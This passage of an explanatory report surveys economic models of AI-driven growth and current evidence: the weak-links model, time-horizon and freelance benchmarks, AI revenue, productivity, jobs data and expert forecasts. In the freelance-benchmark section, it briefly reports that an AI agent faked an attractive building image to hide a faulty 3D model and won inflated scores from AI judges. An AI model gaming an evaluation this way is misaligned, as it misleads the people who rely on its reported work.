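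AI capability can also improve in only a narrow range of tasks. Cunningham and colleagues describe an explosion in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms, where it can check results quickly, but doesn't get rapidly better at most of the work people pay for. AI research would then accelerate without explosive economic growth.

### Resources, regulation and what people buy

Machines need land, energy and metals. Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources earn less than 5% of world income, which suggests that they aren't yet a serious constraint. If that share stays at 5% and machines do everything else, long-run growth is 20 times (1/0.05) the growth rate of technology, so technology that improved by 1.5% a year would produce 30% annual growth.

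The economy could still reach the limit quickly. People use less than a five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface, but if energy use grew by 30% a year, it would match all of that sunlight after about 32 years. By then the economy would be thousands of times larger than today's, unless resources became more expensive and slowed growth first. Resources therefore affect how long an explosion could last much more than whether it could start.

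Regulation could slow growth sooner. Forethought's 50% excludes any human decision to slow things down, and most of the other models leave out regulation. As a rough illustration from the capital equation, rules that blocked half of all investment would cut growth from 30% to 12.5% in an economy with a saving rate of 25% and an *A* of 1.4. A country with such rules would still grow extremely fast, but a rival that started at the same size without them would have an economy more than four times as large after ten years. Governments would be under great pressure to relax the rules, though they might accept slower growth if they thought relaxing them was dangerous enough.

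Finally, explosive growth in machines need not mean explosive growth in consumption, because customers may still prefer a person for some work. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which machines can build machines without human help, but consumer goods and services still need human labour. If capital and labour have equal weight in making them, and the capital stock grows by 30% a year, consumption grows by about 14% a year. If more machines can't make up for a shortage of human labour at all, consumption can grow only as fast as people become more productive.

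## Growth models in which bottlenecks slow the effect

A computer chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, but American income per head still grows by about 2% a year. The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti think this is because people still do many essential tasks hardly any faster than before. They call these tasks weak links, another name for bottlenecks, and build a growth model around them in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). Growth can still explode in their model, but usually only after decades in which AI has surprisingly little effect.

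### What a free task is worth

The model treats the economy as a long list of tasks, all of them essential. Total output *Y* depends on the amount *Y*<sub>i</sub> of each task:

*Y*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> = Σ α<sub>i</sub>*Y*<sub>i</sub><sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>

Here α<sub>i</sub> is the importance of task *i*, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is below one, the exponent is negative, so a task in unlimited supply adds nothing to the sum on the right. In a competitive economy, each task's share of that sum equals its share of spending. Suppose tasks with a combined share *s* become free and unlimited, and nothing else changes. The sum shrinks to 1 − *s* of its old value, and output rises by the factor

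(1 − *s*)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

When σ is 0.5, making half of the economy free would double output, just as making design instant would halve the length of a project split equally between design and testing. The gain is much smaller when σ is lower.

| Share of spending that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
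| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

*Output afterwards, starting from 1.*

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country only 2% richer. This assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5. The 2% share is roughly the size of the publishing industry, which includes software companies, so it leaves out the programs that banks and carmakers write for themselves.

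Jones's figure for the gain from replacing all cognitive labour is 19%, according to Conversable Economist, a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published his essay. The figure assumes that cognitive labour makes up half of all economic inputs, and it matches the formula if σ is 0.2. In their March draft, Jones and Tonetti count cognitive labour as only a third of GDP but set σ at 0.3, which also gives 19% (they print 18%). With a σ of 0.5, the gain would be 50% if cognitive labour's share is a third and 100% if it is half.

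The condition that nothing else changes is very restrictive, because it means that the people who used to do cognitive work do nothing afterwards. If cognitive labour, other labour and capital each earn a third of GDP, σ is 0.3, and the displaced workers double the amount of other labour, output would rise by about 48%. The formula also leaves out any extra investment or research that free cognitive labour would make possible. The formula is a good illustration of how bottlenecks work, but 19% is not a forecast of AI's effect on the economy.

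### How hard tasks are to replace

Nobody can measure σ directly, but economists have estimated how easily capital replaces labour in general. Gechert and colleagues' survey of these estimates supports an average of 0.3, while newer estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such figures as upper limits for σ, because capital can also replace labour by taking over new tasks, which σ does not include.

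They find further evidence in the share of business income earned by information technology, which was about 3.7% before the dot-com boom, 4.3% at the boom's height and about 3% recently. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms would have responded to falling prices by buying so many that the share rose. This is strong evidence about past computers but weaker evidence about AI, which may take over tasks that computers couldn't do at any price.

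### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti also studied how much of past growth came from automation. They used official US data on output, labour and capital, mainly for private business from 1950 to 2023, and also looked at farming and four industries. There are no statistics on which tasks machines do, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. It listed at least 100 essential tasks for each sector, all of which people could in principle do, and estimated how far machines had taken over each one in each decade.

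By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In an average year they took over 1.7% of the tasks that people still did. Jones and Tonetti then split the growth of total factor productivity into parts:

productivity growth = *z* + *h* + *s*<sub>K</sub>(*m* − *h*)

Here *h* is how fast people get better at their tasks, *m* is how fast machines get better at theirs, *s*<sub>K</sub> is capital's share of income, and *z* is everything else. In private business, *z* and *h* together came to at most −0.1% a year. Capital's share averaged 35%, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Together, these figures give the actual productivity growth of about 1.2% a year.

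A firm automates a task when the machine costs as much as the worker, so it gains nothing at first. The gain comes in later years, as the machine keeps improving and a worker would not have. To see how much this mattered, Jones and Tonetti imagined that machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving at the ones they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that almost no income would have gone to capital, and further improvements would hardly have mattered. At least 87% of later productivity growth would have disappeared.

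The 87% depends heavily on ChatGPT's history of automation, which Jones and Tonetti in January called the key "weak link" in their results. If that history overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the minimum lead of machines over people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the data would no longer show that machines improved much faster. The lost share of growth also depends on the assumed σ. It is 57% if σ is 0.1 and 134% if σ is 0.5, and a share above 100% means that everything else was pulling productivity down. In a February talk they attributed around half of past growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Chad Jones & Chris Tonetti on Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). Automation was probably a major source of growth, but the exact percentage is unreliable.

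### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti project growth with a model in which the economy spends part of its output on research. New ideas make machines better, so firms automate more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Their research equation uses Bloom's ratio of a third.

They ran the model at two speeds. In one scenario, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. For each speed, they consider three long-run possibilities. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes. If about 3% of tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls to around 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. In the middle case, the share of tasks that people do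 shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

At the slower speed, all three paths look the same for about 75 years. Someone living in that economy couldn't tell from growth figures whether it was heading for explosive growth or near-stagnation.

| Version, all 2026 | Scenario | Growth per year in 2040 | Income per person in 2040, relative to trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Past pattern | 1.8% | 1.04 |
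| March | Past pattern | 2.2% | 1.03 |
| March | Computer industry's pace | 9.6% | 2.4 |
| May | Past pattern | 2.3% | 1.04 |
| May | Computer industry's pace | 13.0% | 3.2 |

The latest figures, from May, come from a talk by Jones. By 2080, growth in his slower scenario is only 3% a year, and income is 38% above the trend.

The date of the explosion changed much more between drafts. In January, Jones and Tonetti roughly estimated that income would become infinite after 178 years. In March, the middle case had no explosion at the slower speed, but at the computer industry's pace income became infinite before 2060. The early date comes from a scenario that the January draft didn't include. The explosion disappeared from the slower scenario mostly because they cut σ from 0.5 to 0.3. A lower σ also reduces the estimated lead of machines over people, because less improvement in machines is then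 enough to explain past growth.

They sum up the strength of the feedback in one number:

Φ = λ/(1 − φ) × (θ<sub>h</sub> + θ<sub>m</sub>*s*<sub>K</sub>/(1 − *s*<sub>K</sub>))

The first part of Φ is the research ratio, which is one third. θ<sub>h</sub> and θ<sub>m</sub> measure how much a 1% increase in ideas improves people and machines, respectively, and θ<sub>h</sub> is set at 0.5. Growth explodes if Φ is above one. In the March draft, *s*<sub>K</sub>/(1 − *s*<sub>K</sub>) settles at about 0.57 in the middle case. Φ is then 0.95 with the θ<sub>m</sub> for private business (4.13) and 2.06 with the θ<sub>m</sub> for computers (9.96). In January, Φ was 1.40.

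If Φ is below one, growth eventually settles at Φ*n*/(1 − Φ), where *n* is population growth. With population growing by 1% a year, long-run growth is 9% a year if Φ is 0.90 and 19% if Φ is 0.95. If Φ is above one, growth explodes. Nobody can measure the inputs precisely enough to tell these cases apart. The near-term figures for the slower scenario vary less from draft to draft, because every draft fits the same history and assumes that AI will continue it.

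That assumption matters a great deal. When Jones and Tonetti assumed in the January draft that AI would make research 25% more productive in a single, permanent improvement, projected income in 2040 was 22% above the trend instead of 4%.

In the May version, the faster scenario begins in 2020 with growth of 4.7% a year. That did not happen, so its dates are best read as years since the whole economy began to improve as fast as computers. Over the first 30 years, income per person rises more than 40-fold, compared with the world's 33-fold rise between 1800 and 2000. So a model designed to show how weak links slow growth can still produce a bigger transition than the worldwide Industrial Revolution. Jones and Tonetti regard their two scenarios as extremes and expect something in between.

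Weak links could also make AI dangerous while it is still too limited to raise output by much. A faulty rubber seal was enough to destroy the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, though the rest of the shuttle worked. Jones warns that someone could similarly do great harm by using AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### Acemoglu's estimate and what followed

Daron Acemoglu's well-known low estimate covers only ten years and uses a simpler method. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he assumed that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within a decade, and that doing so would cut the cost of each by about 14%. Multiplying these figures gives a rise in total factor productivity of about 0.7% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

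All three inputs reflected the AI of that time. For example, the savings came from experiments with early chatbots, and the 23% came from research on computer vision. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of these choices in June 2024 and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points *a year*, as Jones and Tonetti report. That is about ten times the earlier estimate and would raise productivity by roughly 7% over the decade.

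AI can now do much longer and harder tasks than in 2024, so Acemoglu's result is a poor forecast for current systems. His method is still useful for estimating savings on existing work if the inputs are up to date. But it leaves out AI's effect on the pace of research, which is the main cause of rapid growth in models of explosive growth.

Later estimates have not converged. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* applies growth rates from Acemoglu and eight other sources to US GDP up to 2035. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI's figures are for gross world product and McKinsey's are for productivity in 47 countries. It also mixes estimates of what AI could do in 2023 with models of AI that can do almost everything, so part of the disagreement is about which technology to study.

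### Will innovation go where the bottlenecks are?

In the Jones and Tonetti model, a new idea improves machines by the same proportion at every task they can do. Dominic Coey objects to this in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a reply to the January draft. He expects companies to direct research at the bottlenecks, because improvements there would be worth most.

Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia formalize a similar idea in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026). In their model, machines get better at a task as they gather data on it. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the ones with little data hold back the rest, so investors put more capital into them. As long as σ is below a limit that depends on how quickly extra data loses its value, automation spreads until machines do everything. A low σ therefore makes bottlenecks more severe but also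 gives investors more reason to remove them.

This is a good reason not to treat the current list of bottlenecks as permanent. But employers have always had an incentive to automate expensive work, and the historical rate of 1.7% a year already reflects that incentive. Extra money also can't speed up a process that takes a fixed amount of time, such as a clinical trial that follows patients for five years. The objection is strongest if AI makes research on bottlenecks much more productive, as well as more profitable.

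### Digital workers and robots

Coey also suggests treating AI as a growing stock of digital workers, separate from ordinary machines. Investment would increase their number much faster than the human population grows, easing the shortage of labour. But in the Jones and Tonetti model, anything a firm can buy to do a task already counts as capital, so digital workers would change the result only if they could do tasks that machines otherwise couldn't, or improved faster than machines have in the past.

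In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), Peter McCluskey responds to a talk by Jones and a version of the model with a σ of 0.2. He expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He accepts that weak links such as energy will remain, but expects few of them to involve human labour. He argues that if machines can do all the human tasks that growth requires, it no longer matters how hard those tasks are to replace.

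Jones and Tonetti give examples of work they think people will probably do for at least several more decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. McCluskey expects that by about 2030 AI will be better than people at any of these tasks that are needed for growth. He thinks their different expectations about robots explain nearly all of his disagreement with Jones about growth.

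His evidence for the date is thin. He relies partly on METR's measurements of time horizons, which mostly cover software tasks, and his claim that the trend extends to physical work is a prediction. He also cites robots that have learned delicate movements, which is more relevant but doesn't show that they can work reliably and cheaply in millions of different buildings. Jones points out that self-driving cars have already taken more than 20 years, counting from a famous robot-car race in 2005. Driving was a single task with enormous commercial value, so the delay is a warning. But the learning methods available for most of those years were much less general than today's.

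### Can past data describe AI?

The industry data in the model end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could have had much effect on them. McCluskey thinks AI became a different kind of technology about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another. If he is right, the historical pace of automation is a poor guide to its future pace, and the change may take years to appear in national statistics.

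Coey argues that AI might raise φ by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, and raise λ by helping them choose better experiments, while Jones and Tonetti keep both at their historical values. Coey also notes that their model has only one stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves itself faster than everything else improves. These are real omissions, but Coey doesn't estimate how much they matter, and he admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than building a better model.

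The models also simplify by assuming that either a person or a machine does each task, when in practice people often work with AI on the same task. If AI makes a nurse or an electrician better at work that still needs a person, the weak link gets stronger, and growth could rise well before full automation. Jones and Tonetti's results suggest that people have improved slowly at the tasks they kept, but those results cover a period before AI could help with most of those tasks.

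### What the two kinds of model disagree about

Both kinds of model allow for bottlenecks and explosive growth. In the Jones and Tonetti model, output depends only on capital once machines do every task, as in the simplest models of full automation. Every task is also essential in Epoch AI's GATE model, yet growth there becomes explosive well before full automation. The choice of research equation doesn't distinguish the two kinds either, since even Bloom's pessimistic ratio leads to explosive growth if machines do enough of the work.

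There is a similar debate about bottlenecks in AI research itself. Besides the computing power that Whitfill and Wu study, Cunningham and colleagues consider human judgement and data as possible bottlenecks. If the number of AI systems doing research grows while the number of people with good research judgement stays the same, each extra copy contributes less. This makes the condition for self-sustaining progress harder to meet, although the condition itself doesn't change. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, progress slows unless doubling the total research done so far more than doubles AI's efficiency and its capability meets a similar condition.

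The main disagreement is about how quickly the last human tasks will be automated, and σ determines how much growth to expect in the meantime. By ChatGPT's count, people still did 19% of tasks in private business in 2023. If machines kept taking over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, the human share would take about 170 years to fall to 1%. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2%, it would take about 70. The simulations reach high growth sooner than this because automation speeds up as research advances.

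For the human share to fall to 1% by 2040, machines would have to take over about 16% of the remaining tasks every year, more than nine times the historical rate. Growth of 30% a year might not require quite so much automation, but still far more than the historical pace provides. People would notice well before 2040, because every four years machines would take over half of the tasks people still do.

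## What economic data show about AI so far

Nobody keeps an official count of the tasks that machines take over, so researchers have to look for any acceleration in automation in other data. AI systems are improving very quickly, and the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has grown 16-fold since the start of 2025. But output per hour in American businesses grew only about 2% over the latest year.

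### Time horizons

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The team timed skilled people on a large set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the success rate on a curve fitted to its results is 50%.

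The best model at the time had a time horizon of about an hour, and that figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Using new, harder tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the more recent doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest time horizon of any public model at 27 hours. At the earlier pace, the longest time horizon would have reached about seven hours.

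The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the estimates in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the time horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The true value of a 27-hour estimate could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

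METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and that the human times are for someone new to the project. A 27-hour time horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do half of all jobs that take a person 27 hours. METR expects time horizons for other valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds that the original tasks were unrealistically tidy, since a computer could score all of them, none involved working with others, and mistakes seldom had lasting consequences.

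METR's November update included some messier tasks, and AI did worse on them. Models had to design new tests of AI, but METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

AI companies' records of their own research show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that AI succeeds at 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, which implies a time horizon about a tenth as long as METR's. Using the stricter standard of 80% success, Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that time horizons based on METR's tasks are 33 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. METR measures tasks by how long they take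 newcomers, which may explain up to a tenfold difference, since an expert can be that much faster. But the success rate at OpenAI rose from 23% in March to 46%, so AI is also improving quickly at real work.

### Freelance work

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on projects that somebody paid for. Its 240 jobs come from 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork and include animation, architecture, data analysis and product design. The median job took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

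*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of AI agents on freelance projects in October 2025, when the best agent passed on 2.5% of them. The highest score was 16.1% by the middle of 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, and 41.3% on 10 November 2026, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). The score has therefore doubled about every three months, but this can't continue for long because two more doublings would take it past 100%. The latest jump comes from a single model, Claude Fable 5.2, and the runner-up scored 21.3%.

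Human judging makes these results more convincing than those of many cheaper tests. When the researchers tried AI judges instead, the judges gave one AI model nearly three times the score it deserved. That model had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was faulty.

Even so, AI that can do 41% of these projects can't necessarily do 41% of remote work. The test excludes physical work, jobs that require talking to the client, and projects whose results take a long time to judge. AI does best at sound effects, logos, reports and collecting data. It still often fails when many files have to fit together, as in the plans for a house.

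### Users and revenue

More than a billion people use AI, but the number of users is a poor measure of how much work it does. In 2024, Americans used generative AI for at most 3.5% of their working hours. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports a survey of 1,106 employed Americans, published in August 2026, in which one in five said AI now does work they once gave to a colleague or contractor. This is closer to replacing labour than asking a chatbot a question, but the survey result doesn't show how much work each person gives to AI.

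Revenue is a better measure of how much AI is worth to its users. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Date | Combined annualised revenue | Growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.6-fold |
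| August 2026 | $105 billion | 3.5-fold |

Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year. The revenue total is somewhat inflated, because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Growth may also have slowed during 2026, since revenue nearly doubled in the first three months and then took about four months to double again.

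You and Bye offer two explanations for the boom. AI coding agents may have become good enough for widespread use around the end of 2025, in which case growth should slow once most programmers have them. Or each improvement in AI may open up a new market, in which case growth could continue as long as AI keeps improving.

Revenue is an imperfect guide to AI's effect on output. Customers may gain far more than they pay, but some of the money replaces other spending, and AI companies pay much of it to suppliers of chips and electricity. By the summer of 2026, the generative AI industry was earning nearly $200 billion a year, which You and Bye estimate is roughly a thousandth of the world economy. Even an extremely useful industry of that size could be hard to see in growth statistics.

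### Growth, productivity and labour's share

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November 2026 (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). Output therefore rose by about 1.1% during the quarter. That is fast for a rich country, but part of the growth comes from building AI infrastructure, which would raise GDP for a while even if the AI turned out to be useless.

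Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking rose from 0.7% to 1.4% of American GDP by the first quarter of 2026. If the whole increase had happened in one year, it would have added at most 0.7 percentage points to that year's growth. The actual contribution was smaller because many of the chips are imported, and imports don't count towards American output. It was smaller still if the increase took more than a year. Data centres are a major reason investment is growing, but they explain only a modest part of total growth.

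Productivity is a better place to look for the effects of using AI. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. That is faster than the 1.5% a year that forecasters often treat as normal, but slower than during the productivity boom between 1995 and 2004. The total doesn't show how much of this growth is due to AI.

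The fall in labour's share of income is more striking. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Automation would reduce labour's share, but so would anything else that raised profits, and the share was falling long before generative AI existed.

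### Jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from a study of payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. In August 2025, they reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs, where AI can do much of the work, had fallen by 13% relative to people of the same age in less exposed jobs, even after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm. A revision with more data, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced in August 2026, puts the gap at 19% but finds no widespread displacement of workers.

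Part of the 19% gap could come from growth in other jobs, and some employers may have cut back on young programmers after hiring too many during the pandemic, so the gap doesn't mean that AI destroyed 19% of these jobs. Comparing jobs within the same firm rules out some other causes, but not those that affect a single occupation across many firms.

Studies from other countries find less:

| Country | What researchers compared | Result |
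|---|---|---|
| France | Permanent hiring of young people in more and less exposed occupations since late 2022 | Hiring fell more in exposed occupations, with no visible fall in total employment |
| Denmark | Earnings and hours of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, 2023–2024 | Effects of chatbots close to zero |
| Canada | Hiring in jobs with different exposure to AI | No broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially |

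The French result, from the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026), can be reconciled with the American one. If a firm has 100 employees and ten leave each year, hiring eight replacements instead of ten cuts recruitment by a fifth but the workforce by only 2%. Young people looking for their first job would notice the change long before it was visible in total employment.

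The Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of workers to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their time on average, and the researchers ruled out effects larger than 1% on earnings or hours. This is strong evidence about early chatbots, but the data end before companies began using AI agents that can do hours of work alone.

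The Canadian study raises the most doubt about the American result. Statistics Canada found that hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026). A weak job market can hurt young people in every kind of job, because firms tend to stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. Together, the studies make it likely that AI has reduced some entry-level hiring, but the loss is far too small to show up in total employment.

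### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked more systematically for evidence that computing and AI would cross a boundary after which improvements feed on one another and growth rises rapidly. He derived several signs that should appear beforehand and compared them with the data. One sign was rising productivity growth, but productivity growth was falling. He concluded that the singularity was not near, as he had in a 2015 draft.

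The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) regularly updates three of his six tests and adds others.

| Nordhaus's sign | Stanford's assessment on 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Not tracked, because it is hard to measure |
| Productivity growth rises | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rises | Still rising along its old trend |
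| Capital grows faster than output | Not tracked, because it could move either way |
| Information technology's share of capital rises | Rising on all three measures |
| More productivity growth escapes the statistics | Not tracked, for lack of regular estimates |

The fourth sign is ambiguous because machines that do all the work might each produce much more than today's capital does. Output would then eventually grow faster than capital, whereas Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output.

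Two of the tracker's 12 indicators show strong evidence of a transformation: capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital. Four show mild evidence and six are neutral. The researchers see "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

The researchers use data up to 2019 to estimate how much each indicator normally varies, then simulate its later path as if its trend had stopped in 2010. An indicator counts as strong evidence if it is higher than in at least 95% of the simulations, and as mild evidence if it is higher than in 80%. An indicator can therefore score well simply by continuing a rise that began before generative AI, as both of the strong ones have. With 12 indicators, one would expect two or three to reach the mild level by chance.

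The most informative indicator may be the share of each dollar spent on electronics that eventually goes to owners of capital, including at the companies that supply the parts and materials. The tracker estimates this share, which Nordhaus didn't use. If machines could make more machines without any human labour, the share would be 100%, and in the simplest growth models capital could then drive growth alone. The share has been flat or falling slightly, so the supply chain that makes computers shows no sign of needing fewer people.

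### What the statistics miss

GDP could understate AI's effect because it measures what people buy at market prices. According to Epoch AI, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If customers used ten times as much AI after a year of such price declines, they would spend nearly a quarter less on it. Statisticians try to correct for falling prices, but this is difficult when companies keep replacing one model with a better one.

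GDP also leaves out most of the value of free services. Suppose someone uses a free chatbot to write a letter that a lawyer would have charged $200 for. The person is better off, but measured output falls by $200 unless the lawyer finds other work. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab is working on a measure, GDP-B, that tries to include such benefits, and plans to add it to the tracker.

Some output is missing from the statistics for more mundane reasons. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has other companies make them abroad, so American statistics miss most of the income it generates at home. Epoch AI estimates that US growth has been about 0.3 percentage points higher than officially reported, and that the gap could reach 2 points by 2028.

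Productivity gains can also arrive late. While a firm trains its staff and reorganises around AI, it pays for work that produces little it can sell. Statisticians mostly count this spending as a cost, although it is an investment. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the result a productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises. American factories needed decades to reorganise around electric motors, and steam added almost nothing to British growth before 1830.

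These problems could hide a moderate rise in growth, but not an explosive one. If American growth had doubled from 2% to 4% without appearing in the statistics, unmeasured output would have to be increasing by roughly $600 billion every year, or more than $4,000 per household. Free chatbots might be worth that much to some families, but their value would have to rise by the same amount again each year.

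### Telling the two kinds of transition apart

An ordinary general-purpose technology might raise productivity growth by a percentage point or so for a decade or two, as it spreads through the economy. If AI is one of these, AI companies' revenue growth would slow as their markets filled up, and capital's share of income would eventually level off. If AI's effect is much larger, productivity growth would keep rising, and capital's share would move towards 100%, including in the factories that make machines.

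Both patterns start similarly, with rapid adoption, heavy investment and weak productivity figures. In the slower scenario of Jones and Tonetti's model, the paths to explosive growth and near-stagnation look the same for about 75 years. Current data do rule out the claim that explosive growth has already begun. They also make the fastest model results look wrong, such as the 23% growth for 2027 in the standard version of GATE.

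A faster transition would be easier to recognise. If productivity growth doubled every three years from its current 2%, it would reach 8% in six years, well above the fastest rates the United States reached in the twentieth century. The AI industry's revenue might provide an earlier signal. If it kept tripling every year, You and Bye calculate, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, so either its growth will slow before then or AI will have transformed the economy.

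They don't treat this as a forecast, and one more year of tripling would do little to settle whether advanced AI would be a bigger transition than the Industrial Revolution. If OpenAI and Anthropic together pass $300 billion in annual revenue by August 2027, You and Bye expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry eventually, even if the technology then stops improving. A trillion dollars is only about 1% of the world economy, a share that an ordinary general-purpose technology could easily reach.

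## What experts, forecasters and markets expect

Most economists expect AI to raise growth only moderately, even if the technology improves extremely fast. In a survey that ended in February 2026, the median economist forecast that the American economy would grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, or by 3.5% if AI surpassed people at most kinds of work by 2030. Explosive growth would be nearly nine times as fast as the higher forecast. Long-term interest rates don't point to explosive growth soon either, but they are much harder to interpret than a survey.

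### What economists and others forecast

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average and paid experts $100 an hour, so they had more reason to think carefully than in an ordinary poll. But only 3% of the invited experts finished it, and only two of the economists came from a list of especially prominent ones, such as Nobel laureates.

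Respondents judged which of three scenarios would best match AI's abilities at the end of 2030.

| Scenario | Research and software | Physical work | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Reviews research as well as a capable PhD student; can do half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day | Unloads dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Runs laboratories that rapidly improve solar cells; can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days | Washes dishes as fast as people; drives taxis anywhere people can drive | 47.4% |
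| Rapid | Cuts years of research to months or days; surpasses all freelance software engineers and paralegals | Helps in any home or factory | 14.0% |

An ability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone uses it for that.

By late 2026, AI had met some of these tests out of order. METR's longest time horizon is 27 hours, which is more than three working days. AI has therefore probably passed the slow scenario's test of doing half of day-long software jobs, although METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work. The moderate scenario requires almost all five-day jobs, which AI can't yet do, and robotaxis still operate only in certain places. In mathematics, however, AI has already reached the rapid scenario. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous open problems, in September 2026, and AI had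 solved hundreds of other important problems by October, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Some respondents had expected such unevenness, and those who departed from the scenarios as written mostly assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

The growth forecasts are averages over five years, and the ranges run from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th.

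| Group | All scenarios, 2045–2049 | Rapid scenario, 2025–2029 | Rapid scenario, 2045–2049 | 80% range for the rapid scenario, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

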